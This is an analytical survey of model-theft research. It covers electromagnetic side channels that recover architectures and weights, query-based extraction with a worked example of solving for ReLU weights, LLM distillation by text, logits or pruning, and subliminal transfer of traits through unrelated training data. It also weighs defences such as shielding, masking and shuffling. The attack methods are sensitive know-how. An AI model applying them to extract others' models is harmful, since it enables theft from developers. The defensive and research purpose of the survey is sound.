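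A GPU's memory clock and voltage regulators constantly emit radio waves. Reading or writing memory changes the strength of these waves, much as a voice changes the strength of an AM radio signal. Each type of layer uses memory in a different pattern over time. The researchers recorded the signal near 5 GHz with an antenna and a radio receiver that fit in a backpack. They then filtered out noise and gave the signal to a neural network that identifies the type of layer running at each moment and then estimates the layer's dimensions.

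Training this network took many labelled examples, which are laborious to make from radio recordings. The researchers therefore trained it first on records of memory use, which Nvidia's software produces automatically. These records came from 2,300 network designs. They then trained it on radio signals from 260 more designs. This raised the accuracy on layers from 92.5% to 97.6%.

They tested ModelSpy on 260 other designs and five gaming GPUs, from the RTX 3060 to the RTX 4060 Ti. From one metre away, it identified the layer type correctly for 97.6% of moments and got 94.0% of the dimensions right. The recordings lasted 0.12 seconds on average.

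On one of the GPUs, accuracy on layers was 86.7% at five metres but 42.3% at seven. The researchers put the working range at six metres. Through wood, glass or concrete, accuracy on layers stayed above 90%. Concrete reduced accuracy on dimensions only from 88.4% to 85.7%.

The 97.6% figure overstates how complete the recovered architectures are, because layers that run longer count for more. To get the right sequence, an attacker would have to insert, delete or substitute an average of about 14 layers per 100, and 20 per 100 for the deep classifier ResNet-101. The tests also used batches of 64 to 784 pictures. In a car that processes one picture at a time, each layer would have less time to produce a signal, and ModelSpy already did worse on short layers.

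ModelSpy requires no prior knowledge of the model, but it works better when the attacker knows the hardware and software. Its average accuracy on layers fell to 70.5% when it was trained on one GPU and tested on another of a different generation. Accuracy was 66.9% when it was trained on models running in PyTorch and tested on models running in TensorFlow, but training on both restored it to 95.0%.

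ModelSpy read variants of BERT, a small language model by current standards. Xiao and colleagues also show that the attention and feed-forward parts of Llama are visible in its signal, and they expect the attack to extend to models like Llama. Splitting a model across several GPUs would make the attack harder. Xiao and colleagues suggest using several antennas to separate the signals, but leave testing this to later work.

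### How much the attackers already had

Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed the attacks published by then and sorted them by what the attacker has to know. This sorting shows which attacks would be hard to carry out on a real product, but not whether others can repeat them.

The evidence is strongest for reading layers from a trace. Sixteen papers in the review do this on ordinary processors, programmable chips and GPUs, and *BlackJack* independently repeats the attack on microcontrollers. However, these attacks usually assume that the model has a common design. When Horváth and colleagues ran 1 × 4 and 2 × 2 filters on a programmable chip, the traces looked almost the same, so an attacker who expects square filters could mistake the first for the second. Someone who knew to look could still tell them apart by a slight difference in timing.

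The attacks on weights assume more in the attacker's favor. Seven of the eleven in the review assume that the attacker knows the architecture, and two of these also require knowledge of the chip's design. All eleven require the attacker to know the exact inputs. Most researchers demonstrated their method only on the first layer, often on a single filter of nine weights. The review's standard assumptions for every attack also include that the attacker has an identical device to practice on and that the target has no countermeasures.

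| Attack | Position of the sensor | Result | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSI NN | At the chip | Layers, activation functions and weights of small networks | Known inputs |
| TPUXtract | On the chip, without its heat sink | Almost all settings of every layer | The software, and the ability to run other models on the device |
| *BarraCUDA* | Next to the chip, without its heat sink | 9,564 parameters on one device and 316 on another | The architecture, known inputs and an identical device |
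| *Kraken* | On the chip | 288 weights | The architecture and chosen inputs |
| ModelSpy | Up to six metres away | Most layers and dimensions | Training data from similar hardware and software |

TPUXtract also assumes that the attacker can set the victim model's weights to zero, an unusual ability for someone who isn't supposed to have the weights file. ModelSpy requires the least of the attacker.

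### A billion weights, at six minutes each

An attacker doesn't need more traces to recover more weights, because the same traces can be used for all of them. But each trace gets longer as the number of weights grows, and the recordings are already large. In *BarraCUDA*, a single trace of the first layer had 400,000 samples, so 20 million traces take up about 8 terabytes at one byte per sample.

The calculation is the bigger obstacle, since it grows in proportion to the number of weights. At six minutes per weight, a billion weights would take one GPU 100 million hours, or about 11,400 years. Ten thousand GPUs would need nearly 14 months. The total is about a hundred times the GPU time Meta needed to train the largest LLaMA model, which has 65 billion weights. The GPUs differ in speed, but not enough to change the conclusion.

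Better methods would narrow the gap. If computation time falls in proportion to the number of traces, *Kraken*'s best case of 10,000 traces would cut *BarraCUDA*'s time per 8-bit weight from five minutes to ten seconds. At that rate, recovering a billion weights would still take 317 years on one GPU, or 2.8 million GPU-hours.

Early errors make the problem worse because the attacker has to use the weights recovered so far to calculate the inputs to deeper layers and predict their signals. Horváth and colleagues simulated this by adding noise to trained image classifiers. To stay above 77.8% accuracy, MobileNet needed a correlation of 0.9994 between the recovered weights and the real ones. They estimated that current attacks can recover weights with at most 99.75% accuracy, which is too low for MobileNet but would be about enough for another network, DenseNet-121. An attacker with suitable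 data could repair some of the damage by training the recovered model further.

*Kraken* proposes avoiding the problem of scale by targeting public language models that developers have adapted with LoRA. An attacker who knows the base model only has to recover the thin matrices that LoRA adds, which hold far fewer numbers than the model itself.

The researchers looked for such leakage from Llama 3.2 1B running on an RTX 4090, a powerful gaming GPU. With 300,000 traces, they could use a statistical test to tell whether a particular weight in the first layer was fixed or random. They also detected leakage from a metre away, through glass. But finding a weight's value is much harder than detecting that it affects the signal. In this model, each result the chip stores depends on eight weights, and the researchers estimate that isolating one takes up to 2⁴⁴ (about 17.6 trillion) guesses.

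The researchers consider this practical for an attacker with enough computing power, but that seems optimistic. It requires about 500 million times as many guesses as *BarraCUDA* tested for each 16-bit weight. At the same speed, recovering a single weight would take more than 5,000 years, or decades with a hundredth of the traces. The attacker would also have to hold part of the calculation constant, which is difficult because a language model's token vectors are fixed. The researchers mention laser attacks on the chip as a possible way to do this.

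### Would partial statistics be enough?

The security researcher Adnan Siraj Rakin, writing on the blog Computer Architecture Today, agrees that no existing side channel can recover the weights of a large language model. But he argues that an attacker doesn't need them, because coarse information about the weights is often enough to make a copy that gives the same outputs on the inputs the attacker cares about. Such information includes how the developer quantized the weights, how many are zero and how their values are distributed.

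Such statistics are not enough on their own. Shuffling the weights within each matrix of a trained model would leave the number of zeros, the format and the distribution unchanged, but the model would produce nonsense. The sign of every weight would be far more informative, but getting it would again take billions of separate measurements.

Rakin's claim is more plausible as a claim about training. He expects attackers to use the statistics when training a copy on the victim model's answers, and the statistics might give that copy a better start. He reports no experiment measuring this benefit and calls for research on how much it matters. For now, the architecture is the most useful thing these side channels reveal about a large model.

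### Shielding, noise, masking and shuffling

A metal shield weakens the emissions and so helps against an antenna across the room. It does little against someone who owns the device and can open it, as most of these attackers did. After *BarraCUDA* reported its attack, Nvidia advised customers to prevent physical access.

Masking splits a weight into random parts so that no single multiplication uses the weight itself. Suppose the weight is 5. The chip draws a random number, say 12, multiplies the input by 12 and by −7, and adds the two products to get the right answer. Neither multiplication reveals the 5, because the random number is different each time. In 2020 Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu masked a small network on a programmable chip, which made it 2.8 times slower and 2.3 times larger. An attacker can still combine the signals from both multiplications, although this normally takes many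 more traces.

Shuffling changes the order of the multiplications in every run. If nine multiplications occur in random order, the one the attacker wants happens at a given moment in only one run in nine. The correlation falls to about a ninth, and the attacker needs about 81 times as many traces. For 8-bit weights in *BarraCUDA*, that would mean 24 million traces instead of 300,000, which is only slightly more than the researchers needed for some 16-bit weights. An attacker who adds up the signal from all nine moments needs fewer. Shuffling therefore has to cover far more than nine multiplications.

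*BlackJack* does the shuffling with a small extra circuit. In one test, a copy built from the weights an attacker recovered from the protected chip had only 11.7% accuracy. The circuit added about 2.5% to the chip's area, 3% to its power use and less than 1% to its running time. This is much less overhead than masking adds, but the circuit was designed for small processors, and a GPU that handles thousands of threads would need a different design.

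One software defense that adds almost no overhead is to start each sum with the bias, rather than adding it at the end as chips normally do. The attacker then has to guess the bias and the first weight together, which raises the number of guesses from about 35,000 to more than a billion. According to *BarraCUDA*, this works for the 16-bit networks but not the 8-bit ones, which store their biases in a different format.

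These methods protect weights but do little to hide the pattern of memory use that ModelSpy relies on. GPU makers already vary the clock frequency slightly to reduce radio interference, but the signal remains detectable. Xiao and colleagues suggest jamming it. A busy Wi-Fi router lowered the accuracy on layers by 8.7 percentage points when it was one metre from the computer, but had almost no effect at two metres. A jammer strong enough to cover the whole signal could also disrupt nearby Wi-Fi.

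They also suggest running dummy networks alongside the real one, which can slow its answers considerably. A company with its own server room could keep strangers out of range more cheaply, although Xiao and colleagues' preliminary test with a dish antenna worked from more than ten metres away.

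## How much a known architecture saves in extraction by queries

An attacker who knows a model's architecture still needs the weights, and often can approximate them only by querying the model. Knowing the architecture helps little with extraction by training, in which the attacker trains a copy on the model's answers. Exact extraction, which solves for the weights, normally assumes that the attacker already knows the architecture.

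### Training a copy on the answers

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Knockoff Nets*, copied four image classifiers. They sent images to each victim classifier, recorded the probabilities it returned, and trained a second network to reproduce them. For each image, training reduces the sum −Σ pₖ log qₖ, where pₖ is the victim's probability for class k and qₖ is the copy's. The sum is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. Their assumed attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture or training data, or even what its output classes mean.

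All four victims were ResNet-34 networks, a standard 34-layer design. Their training had started from public weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. The researchers sent each victim 60,000 ImageNet photos, many of them unrelated to its task. ImageNet has categories for only 1% of the bird species that one victim recognizes, and for none of the stages of eye disease that another grades.

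The table gives accuracy on the victim's own test images. For the last column, a program learned during the attack which categories of photo to send. It favoured photos that the victim classified confidently and photos on which the copy's output still differed from the victim's, and it spread its choices over the victim's classes.

| Victim's task | Victim | Copy trained on the victim's own images | Copy trained on random ImageNet photos | Copy trained on selected ImageNet photos |
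|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 78.8% | 82.6% | 75.4% | 76.2% |
| 200 bird species | 76.5% | 70.3% | 68.0% | 69.7% |
| 67 indoor scenes | 74.9% | 74.4% | 66.5% | 69.9% |
| 5 stages of diabetic eye disease | 58.1% | 54.3% | 47.7% | 44.6% |

Even random photos produced copies with 82% to 96% of the victim's accuracy. Selecting the photos helped with three of the tasks but failed on eye disease. That victim gave confident answers to every photo, so the program had no useful feedback.

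Selection worked much better when the attacker's pool of 2.2 million images included the victims' training images. On birds, the program then needed 10,000 queries to match the accuracy that random selection reached with 60,000.

Orekondy and colleagues measured only accuracy, not fidelity (how often a copy agrees with its victim). One copy was 3.8 percentage points more accurate than its victim, so the two must disagree on at least 3.8% of the test images.

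### Does the copy need the same architecture?

Every copy in the table was a ResNet-34, like its victim. Orekondy and colleagues argued that working out a model's architecture is "orthogonal" to stealing what it does, and they tested this by giving the copy different architectures, from AlexNet, which is old and fairly simple, to ResNet-101. Copies with more powerful architectures did better. Copying also worked across families, and a ResNet-34 trained on a VGG-16's answers gave results similar to those of a VGG-16 trained on a ResNet-34's answers.

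An attacker can choose an architecture well without knowing anything about the victim, because the best choice is the most capable pretrained network the attacker can afford to train. Companies that distil their own models usually want a smaller student, but a thief doesn't need the copy to be small. Orekondy and colleagues made a reasonable copy of a popular image-analysis service for as little as $30.

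Krishna and colleagues found something similar for language in *Thieves on Sesame Street!* (2020). Their victims were versions of BERT that they had fine-tuned for tasks such as answering questions about a passage. The attacker fine-tuned another BERT on the victim's answers to nonsense queries, some of them random strings of words. They compared the two standard sizes of BERT in all four combinations:

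1. The best copy came from a large attacker and a large victim.
2. A large attacker with a small victim came next.
3. A small attacker with a small victim did worse, although the architectures matched.
4. A small attacker with a large victim did worst.

The best and worst combinations differed by about five points of accuracy. Against the small victim, an attacker who knew the architecture and matched it would have got a worse copy than one who used the larger model. Against the large victim, matching helped, but an attacker who always uses the larger model would have matched it without knowing the architecture.

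In nearly all these tests, the victim and the copy both started from pretrained weights, and this seems to matter more than the architecture. Atli and colleagues re-tested Knockoff Nets in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), adding two smaller victims, a five-layer classifier for road signs and a nine-layer one for everyday objects. According to the survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), they found that a copy with a different architecture from the victim's performed well, provided both networks were pretrained.

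Krishna and colleagues also trained a copy without pretraining, using a small question-answering network called QANet. It learned well from the victim's answers to real questions but much less well from the answers to nonsense. A pretrained network already represents language well, so nonsense queries are enough to teach it the task, whereas a network without pretraining also has to learn the language from the queries.

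Learning which public model a victim model started from can help an attacker more than learning the victim model's dimensions. In the extreme case, when the developer has frozen a public encoder and trained only the last layer, the attacker can solve for that layer with a few hundred queries.

### Guessing the architecture from the answers

An attacker can sometimes infer the architecture from the same answers. In *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (2018), Oh and colleagues trained thousands of small networks to recognize handwritten digits, varying properties such as the number of layers, the activation function and the filter size. They then trained another network, a metamodel, to predict these properties from a network's answers to a fixed set of about 100 images. A stronger version, which also learned which images to send, got about 80% of the properties right on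 average, compared with roughly 35% for random guessing.

The method is limited because the attacker has to train many networks similar to the victim, which takes little compute for digit classifiers but is impossible for a large language model. For bigger image classifiers, Oh and colleagues used a small collection of existing networks and predicted only the architecture family, such as ResNet or VGG.

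Knowing the victim's architecture family also helped in making adversarial examples. The gain was only a few percentage points, because an altered image that fools networks from several families at once usually fools an unknown victim too.

DeepSniffer reported a much larger benefit, but this result suggests that an attacker might have gained some of it without the side channel, by combining several public architectures. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two experiments used different networks and different ways of altering images. Neither measured whether an attacker who knows the architecture needs fewer queries to build an accurate copy.

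### Solving for the weights of two neurons

For exact extraction, *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) treats the network as a cipher and its weights as the secret key. Cryptographers have long studied how to find a key by choosing inputs and comparing the outputs. Neural networks, unlike ciphers, are not designed to resist this attack, only to be accurate.

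The attack relies on ReLU setting negative numbers to zero. A network of ReLU neurons is linear except where a neuron switches on or off, so its graph consists of flat pieces joined at sharp edges. The attacker can work out the weights from these edges.

Suppose a service takes two numbers, x and y, and returns one. The attacker knows that the network has a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons. The real network, which the attacker can't see, is

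f(x, y) = 2 × ReLU(x + 2y − 4) − ReLU(3x − y − 6) + 10

The attacker begins by looking for the points where a neuron switches, keeping y at 0 and varying x.

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The slope is 0 up to x = 2, −3 between x = 2 and x = 4, and −1 after that, so one neuron switches at (2, 0) and another at (4, 0). In a real attack, the switching points aren't whole numbers, so the attacker finds them by binary search, repeatedly halving any interval whose two ends have different slopes.

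The attacker then measures the slope in the x and y directions on each side of a switching point by changing x or y slightly.

| Position | Slope in x | Slope in y |
|---|---|---|
| Just left of (4, 0) | −3 | 1 |
| Just right of (4, 0) | −1 | 5 |
| Change | 2 | 4 |

Only one neuron switches between the two positions. The other contributes equally on both sides, so it cancels out of the difference. The change in slope is therefore proportional to the switching neuron's weights, so that neuron's weight for y must be twice its weight for x. Since the neuron's sum is zero at (4, 0), the sum must be a multiple of x + 2y − 4. At (2, 0), the slopes change by −3 and 1, so the second neuron's sum is a multiple of 3x − y − 6.

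The attacker doesn't yet know the sign of the multiple, which determines whether the first neuron is on where x + 2y − 4 is positive or where it is negative. The size of the multiple doesn't matter, because the output weight can compensate for it.

To settle this, the attacker changes the first sum while keeping the second at 6, its value at (4, 0). The first sum is 7 at (5, 3) and −7 at (3, −3). The service returns 18 at (5, 3) and 4 at (3, −3). The answer at (4, 0) is also 4, so the first neuron is off where its sum is negative. For the second neuron, the attacker compares the answers at (4, −1) and (0, 1), which are 3 and 10, with the answer at (2, 0), which is 10. The answer is the same at (0, 1) and (2, 0), so the second neuron is also off where its sum is negative.

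Only the output layer remains, p × ReLU(x + 2y − 4) + q × ReLU(3x − y − 6) + r. The answers already collected are enough to solve it:

- At (0, 0) both neurons are off, so r = 10.
- At (3, 0) only the second is on, so 3q + 10 = 7 and q = −1.
- At (5, 3) both are on, so 7p − 6 + 10 = 18 and p = 2.

The attacker now has a functionally equivalent copy. Unlike a copy extracted by training, it gives the same output as the original model even for inputs that nobody has tried.

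### What the 2020 attack extracted

Carlini and colleagues extracted networks with one to three hidden layers. In the table, 80-40-20-1 means a network with 80 inputs, hidden layers of 40 and 20 neurons, and one output. The last column gives an upper bound on the difference between the copy's output and the original's for any input in the range they tested.

| Network | Weights and biases, as the paper counts them | Queries | Largest error in an answer |
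|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 602,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 3.0 million | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | 66,000 | 4 × 10⁻¹² |
| 10-20-20-1 | 420 | 140,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 228,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 371,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |

The 420 in the fourth row seems to be an error, because 10 × 20 + 20 × 20 + 20 is 620. The largest network, which recognizes handwritten digits, took less than an hour.

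The attack that Jagielski and colleagues built a year earlier needed about half as many queries for the two networks with one hidden layer, but left errors of up to 0.3 in the weights. An attack by Rolnick and Körding needed 4.2 million queries for the 10-10-10-1 network, 64 times as many, and failed on the 10-20-20-1 network in all ten attempts.

Networks with several hidden layers cause four new problems:

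- A switching point can belong to a neuron in any layer. Carlini and colleagues run the first-layer calculation on all of them. Two points from the same first-layer neuron give the same weights, while points from deeper layers give results that look random and don't repeat.
- The attacker can't set the inputs of a deeper layer freely, and about half of them are zero at any time because the neurons before them are off. Each switching point therefore reveals only some of a neuron's weights. The attacker has to combine partial results that overlap.
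- Errors grow from layer to layer. An error of 10⁻⁶ in the first layer becomes 10⁻⁴ in the second, which can be enough to ruin the third. After extracting each layer, the attack therefore uses further queries to make its weights more precise.
- The signs become hard to find when a layer is wider than the input. The attacker can no longer move one neuron's sum while holding the others still, and has to try every combination of signs. For a layer of 20 neurons, that is about a million combinations. For a layer of 256, it is 2²⁵⁶, which no computer could ever try.

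### Faster signs, deeper networks and answers without scores

Canales-Martínez and colleagues solved the problem of the signs in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024). At a switching point, their attack nudges the input in the direction that affects the neuron most. The output usually changes more on the side where the neuron is on. Other neurons also affect the output, so a single comparison can mislead. The attack therefore makes the comparison at many switching points and uses the majority result. They applied it to an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million parameters. Finding the signs took 30 minutes on a 256-core computer.

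That attack requires the sizes of the weights to be known already. Foerster and colleagues, in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024), combined it with the earlier method, ran the whole process on networks trained on standard data, and found that recovering the sizes, not the signs, now took most of the time. Their example of a full extraction, on a digit classifier with two hidden layers and 16,721 parameters, took 98 minutes. That result is a much better guide to what an attacker could do in 2024 than the 1.2 million figure.

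*Navigating the Deep* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) identified why the recovery of sizes broke down after about three layers. Some switching points give too few independent equations, and points from deeper layers contaminate the results. With both problems corrected, the attack consistently extracted at least eight layers of networks trained on small images.

Returning only the most likely label is a weaker defence than Carlini and colleagues had expected. They thought a service could easily stop their attack by doing this or by adding noise. An attacker who sees only labels can still search for inputs where the label changes, for example from "dog" to "car". These inputs form a boundary made of flat pieces, which bends wherever a neuron switches on or off, so its shape contains information about the weights.

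The first attack of this kind, in 2024, worked only on networks with a few neurons. In 2025 a group that included Carlini and the cryptographer Adi Shamir reported using labels alone to extract nearly a million parameters from an image classifier with 832 neurons in four hidden layers. Noise still hampers all these attacks because they depend on measuring tiny differences.

### The distance to a language model

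The largest networks in this line of research have about a million parameters. gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion, or about 100,000 times as many. The 2020 attack used about 30 queries per parameter on its largest network. Extracting gpt-oss-120b at that rate would take 3.5 trillion queries, or 111 years for a customer sending 1,000 per second.

A bigger obstacle than size is that even a small language model would break most of the conditions the attacks depend on. Carlini and colleagues assume that the attacker can send any numbers as input, but a language model's customer sends tokens, which can't be changed by tiny amounts. They also assume 64-bit arithmetic, while language models typically use 16 bits or fewer, so rounding would hide the small differences that the attack measures.

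Carlini and colleagues also describe ReLU as the only assumption fundamental to their work. They wrote in 2020 that all the best models used ReLU or close relatives of it, which is no longer true. gpt-oss-120b uses SwiGLU, and its attention blocks use softmax. Both functions curve smoothly, so they have no sharp edges for the attack to find.

The output table is the exception because it is linear, so the 2024 attacks on OpenAI's models needed no switching points to recover it. Knowing the exact dimensions of the earlier layers would not have helped those attacks recover more of the model.

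### Copies made without knowing the architecture

Exact extraction may need less prior knowledge than is usually assumed. In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2020), Rolnick and Körding proved that an attacker can often identify a ReLU network's architecture as well as its weights. In the two-neuron example, the attacker could have found the number of neurons by counting the changes in slope. In a deeper network, the switching points of a first-layer neuron lie on a straight line or flat surface, while those of a deeper neuron lie on a line or surface that bends wherever it crosses an earlier neuron's. The attacker can use these bends to work out which layer each neuron belongs to.

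In practice, their program extracted only the first two layers and used far more queries than the attack by Carlini and colleagues, who think many of their own assumptions, other than ReLU, could be removed. Knowing a layer's width mainly helps the attacker decide when to stop searching. An attacker who doesn't know the width can stop once new switching points keep leading back to neurons already found, but may miss a neuron that rarely switches.

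The contrary evidence is stronger for extraction by training. Several attacks assume no knowledge of the architecture and also have no suitable images. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac, 2025) describes how they work. A generator network creates images, the victim returns only labels for them, without probabilities, and several copies learn from those labels. The generator learns to create images on which the copies disagree, because at least one copy must then be wrong and can learn from the victim's label.

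These attacks work, but *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) reports that they need millions of queries, compared with thousands for Knockoff Nets. Older attacks of this kind estimated how small changes in an image would change the victim's answers, which took extra queries for every image.

The results can also be unstable. Nguyen and colleagues ran the best earlier method against a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. The copy's accuracy swung up and down during training, and was 51.43% after 7.4 million queries and 74.10% after 8.8 million. An attacker without real images can't measure the accuracy, so can't tell which version to keep. The accuracy swings because the generator keeps changing the kind of images it makes, and the copy partly forgets what it learned from earlier ones. Nguyen and colleagues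 trained the generator to change less between rounds, which made the accuracy much steadier and up to 10.3% higher.

The attacker in these experiments has none of the usual advantages, and needs the extra queries because it lacks images. An attacker with a public photo collection and no knowledge of the architecture needs perhaps a hundredth as many queries. This is probably why Knockoff Nets is still a standard attack. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses it as one of two attacks, and the other also trains a copy on the victim's answers to an existing dataset.

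### What the knowledge is worth

Knowing the architecture matters most to an attacker who wants to solve for the weights, and the most useful details are the activation function and the pattern of connections. This attack fails if the activation function isn't ReLU or something similar.

Knowing the pattern of connections can greatly reduce the number of unknowns. Suppose the first layer of an image classifier applies 16 filters of 3 by 3 pixels to a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels. The filters have 16 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 432 weights. An attacker who didn't know that the layer was convolutional would treat it as a matrix with 3,072 inputs and 16,384 outputs, which has 50.3 million entries. A sensible attacker would soon notice that nearly all the entries were zero and the rest repeated, but knowing the architecture in advance makes that step unnecessary.

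In extraction by training, knowing the architecture saves computing time but hardly any queries, because the same answers can train any number of candidates. An attacker with 60,000 answers could set aside 5,000, train five different networks on the rest and keep the one that agrees best with the victim on the 5,000. Not knowing the architecture would add four training runs, each of which takes little computing time for image classifiers that start from public weights. The attacker would have to train every candidate only if they wanted to identify the victim's real architecture, and a thief has little reason to do that.

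The saving grows with the cost of a training run. For a network that costs millions to train, even one failed attempt is expensive, so a design that someone else has already tested is valuable. But a good published design could serve the same purpose as the victim's secret one.

When an attacker can train cheaply, the cost of extraction depends on queries and data. In the bird experiments, choosing images well cut the number of queries sixfold when the right images were in the pool. Without any real images, an attacker needs millions of queries. No experiment described here shows a saving of that size from knowing the architecture. Zhao and colleagues note that researchers can't yet predict from theory how hard a model is to extract under given constraints, so these comparisons rest on a small number of tests, mostly with image classifiers. On this evidence, a company that wants to make copying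 expensive should worry more about how many queries a customer can make, and how detailed the answers are, than about whether anyone knows the model's architecture.

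## What leaked architecture or weights add to distillation of language models

Knowing a classifier's architecture saves an attacker few queries, and it helps even less with distilling a language model. Most distillation uses only the text the teacher generates, and the student can have any architecture. Leaked weights would help much more, because whoever holds them could see the teacher's full probabilities and internal vectors, or build the student from the teacher's weights.

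### Training on text alone

In the simplest kind of distillation, a developer sends the teacher model many prompts and fine-tunes a student model on the answers. Training raises the probability that the student gives to each token of an answer. The student's own tokenizer splits the text, so the developer doesn't need the teacher's tokenizer, dimensions or log-probabilities.

A few thousand answers can make a usable training set. The Straits Times article *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a November 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and further trained Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages.

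DeepSeek measured the benefit of this method in its 2025 paper on R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The student solved 72.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, a US mathematics contest. The same Qwen model solved 47.0% after extensive reinforcement learning without a teacher. The method worked well even though the teacher, a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, had a very different architecture from the student, an ordinary network.

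### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Text shows which token the teacher picked but not how likely the other tokens were. A developer with the teacher's logits can train the student to match all the probabilities at once. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), which describes a compressed Polish language model, uses the standard formula:

L = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i and qᵢ is the student's. The developer computes both by dividing the logits by the temperature T and applying the softmax formula. Suppose T is 1 and the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With natural logarithms, L is 0.236 − 0.081 − 0.069, or about 0.085. L is zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. A student trained on text would need many answers to the same prompt to learn the teacher's probabilities.

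The formula compares the two models token by token, so it works directly only if they share a vocabulary. Methods for matching different vocabularies are approximate. Outsiders can often identify the tokenizer, but the logits are harder to get. Services usually return only the top few log-probabilities, if any, and the 2024 attacks that recovered complete lists needed far too many queries to be a practical way to produce training data.

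### Building the student from the teacher

Someone who holds the weights can also shrink the teacher instead of training a new network. In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), researchers at Nvidia developed a method called Minitron, which has three steps:

1. Estimate how much each part of the teacher contributes to its answers.
2. Delete the least important parts. Width pruning removes neurons and attention heads and shortens the hidden vector, while depth pruning removes whole layers.
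3. Train what remains to match the original teacher.

In the third step, the student can also learn to reproduce the vectors that pass between the teacher's layers, which only someone running the weights can see. The Nvidia researchers recommend this when pruning has removed many layers. Otherwise, they found the teacher's probabilities were enough. They also found that retraining the pruned model on these probabilities alone worked better than ordinary training on text.

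Minitron's 8-billion-parameter model used one-fortieth as many training tokens as Nemotron-3 8B, an earlier Nvidia model of the same size, but the two models also differ in other ways. A fairer comparison is with models of equal size that the researchers trained from scratch. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* reports that Minitron models scored up to 16% higher than those on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with less than 3% of the original training data. These figures reflect the combined benefit of the inherited weights and the teacher's probabilities. They exclude the training of the teacher, which a thief wouldn't have had to do either.

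Nvidia's follow-up, *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024), is closer to a thief's situation because the researchers used other companies' models and didn't have the original training data. Briefly fine-tuning the teacher on their own data before distilling it helped. They reduced Mistral NeMo to an 8-billion-parameter model that beat similarly sized open models on common tests. They also cut Llama 3.1 8B to about half its size in two ways, and the version with narrower layers was more accurate than the one with fewer layers. The developers of the Polish model have since used the same method, so it doesn't depend on Nvidia's models or staff.

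| Method | What the developer needs | Could a customer of a closed model do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training on text | Answers | Yes |
| Matching probabilities | Logits and a compatible tokenizer | Only partly, from the top few log-probabilities |
| Matching internal vectors | The weights, in order to run the teacher | No |
| Pruning the teacher | The weights | No |

A leaked configuration file doesn't enable any of these distillation methods because it contains no answers, logits or internal vectors. At most, it could serve as a design for the student model.

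### Traits that travel in unrelated data

A student can acquire more than the visible content of its training text. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) repeats their experiment with two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B:

1. The researchers instruct a copy of the model to love cats, for example. This copy is the teacher.
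2. They ask the teacher to continue sequences of numbers, and remove any answer with a visible reference to the trait.
3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of these sequences.
4. They ask this student 50 questions such as what its favourite animal is, and count how often it names cats.

In Cloud and colleagues' best-known test, a small OpenAI model chose the owl in 12% of its answers at first, and in more than 60% after training only on numbers.

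They also proved a theorem about a teacher and a student that start from identical weights. If the teacher has changed only slightly since then, a small training step on any of its outputs, whatever their subject, moves the student in the same general direction as the teacher's change, or at worst not against it.

A model with only two weights shows why. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The teacher and student both start with weights of (1, 1), and the teacher then acquires a trait that changes its weights by (0, 2), to (1, 3). For the input (3, 1), the teacher returns 6 and the student 4, a gap of 2. An ordinary training step with a step size of 0.1 changes the student's weights by 0.1 × 2 × (3, 1), or (0.6, 0.2). Multiplying the matching entries of the two weight changes and adding the products measures how well the changes agree, which here gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. For any input, this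 sum equals the step size times the square of the gap, here 0.1 × 2², so it can't be negative.

If the student had started from different weights, the gap would also reflect the other differences between the models, and in a large network the same weight might have a different function. The theorem concerns the direction of small steps, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular trait will appear after long training.

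Researchers disagree on how much a shared origin matters. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the models need the same starting weights, because the same slight change in the numbers corresponds to the same trait only when those weights match. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied the models' starting weights, training data, size and architecture separately, and found that subliminal learning required none of them to match. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, which many of the experiments use. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) gives the best current summary, which is that the effect is most consistent when both models derive from the same one. A shared origin therefore seems to help but not to be necessary.

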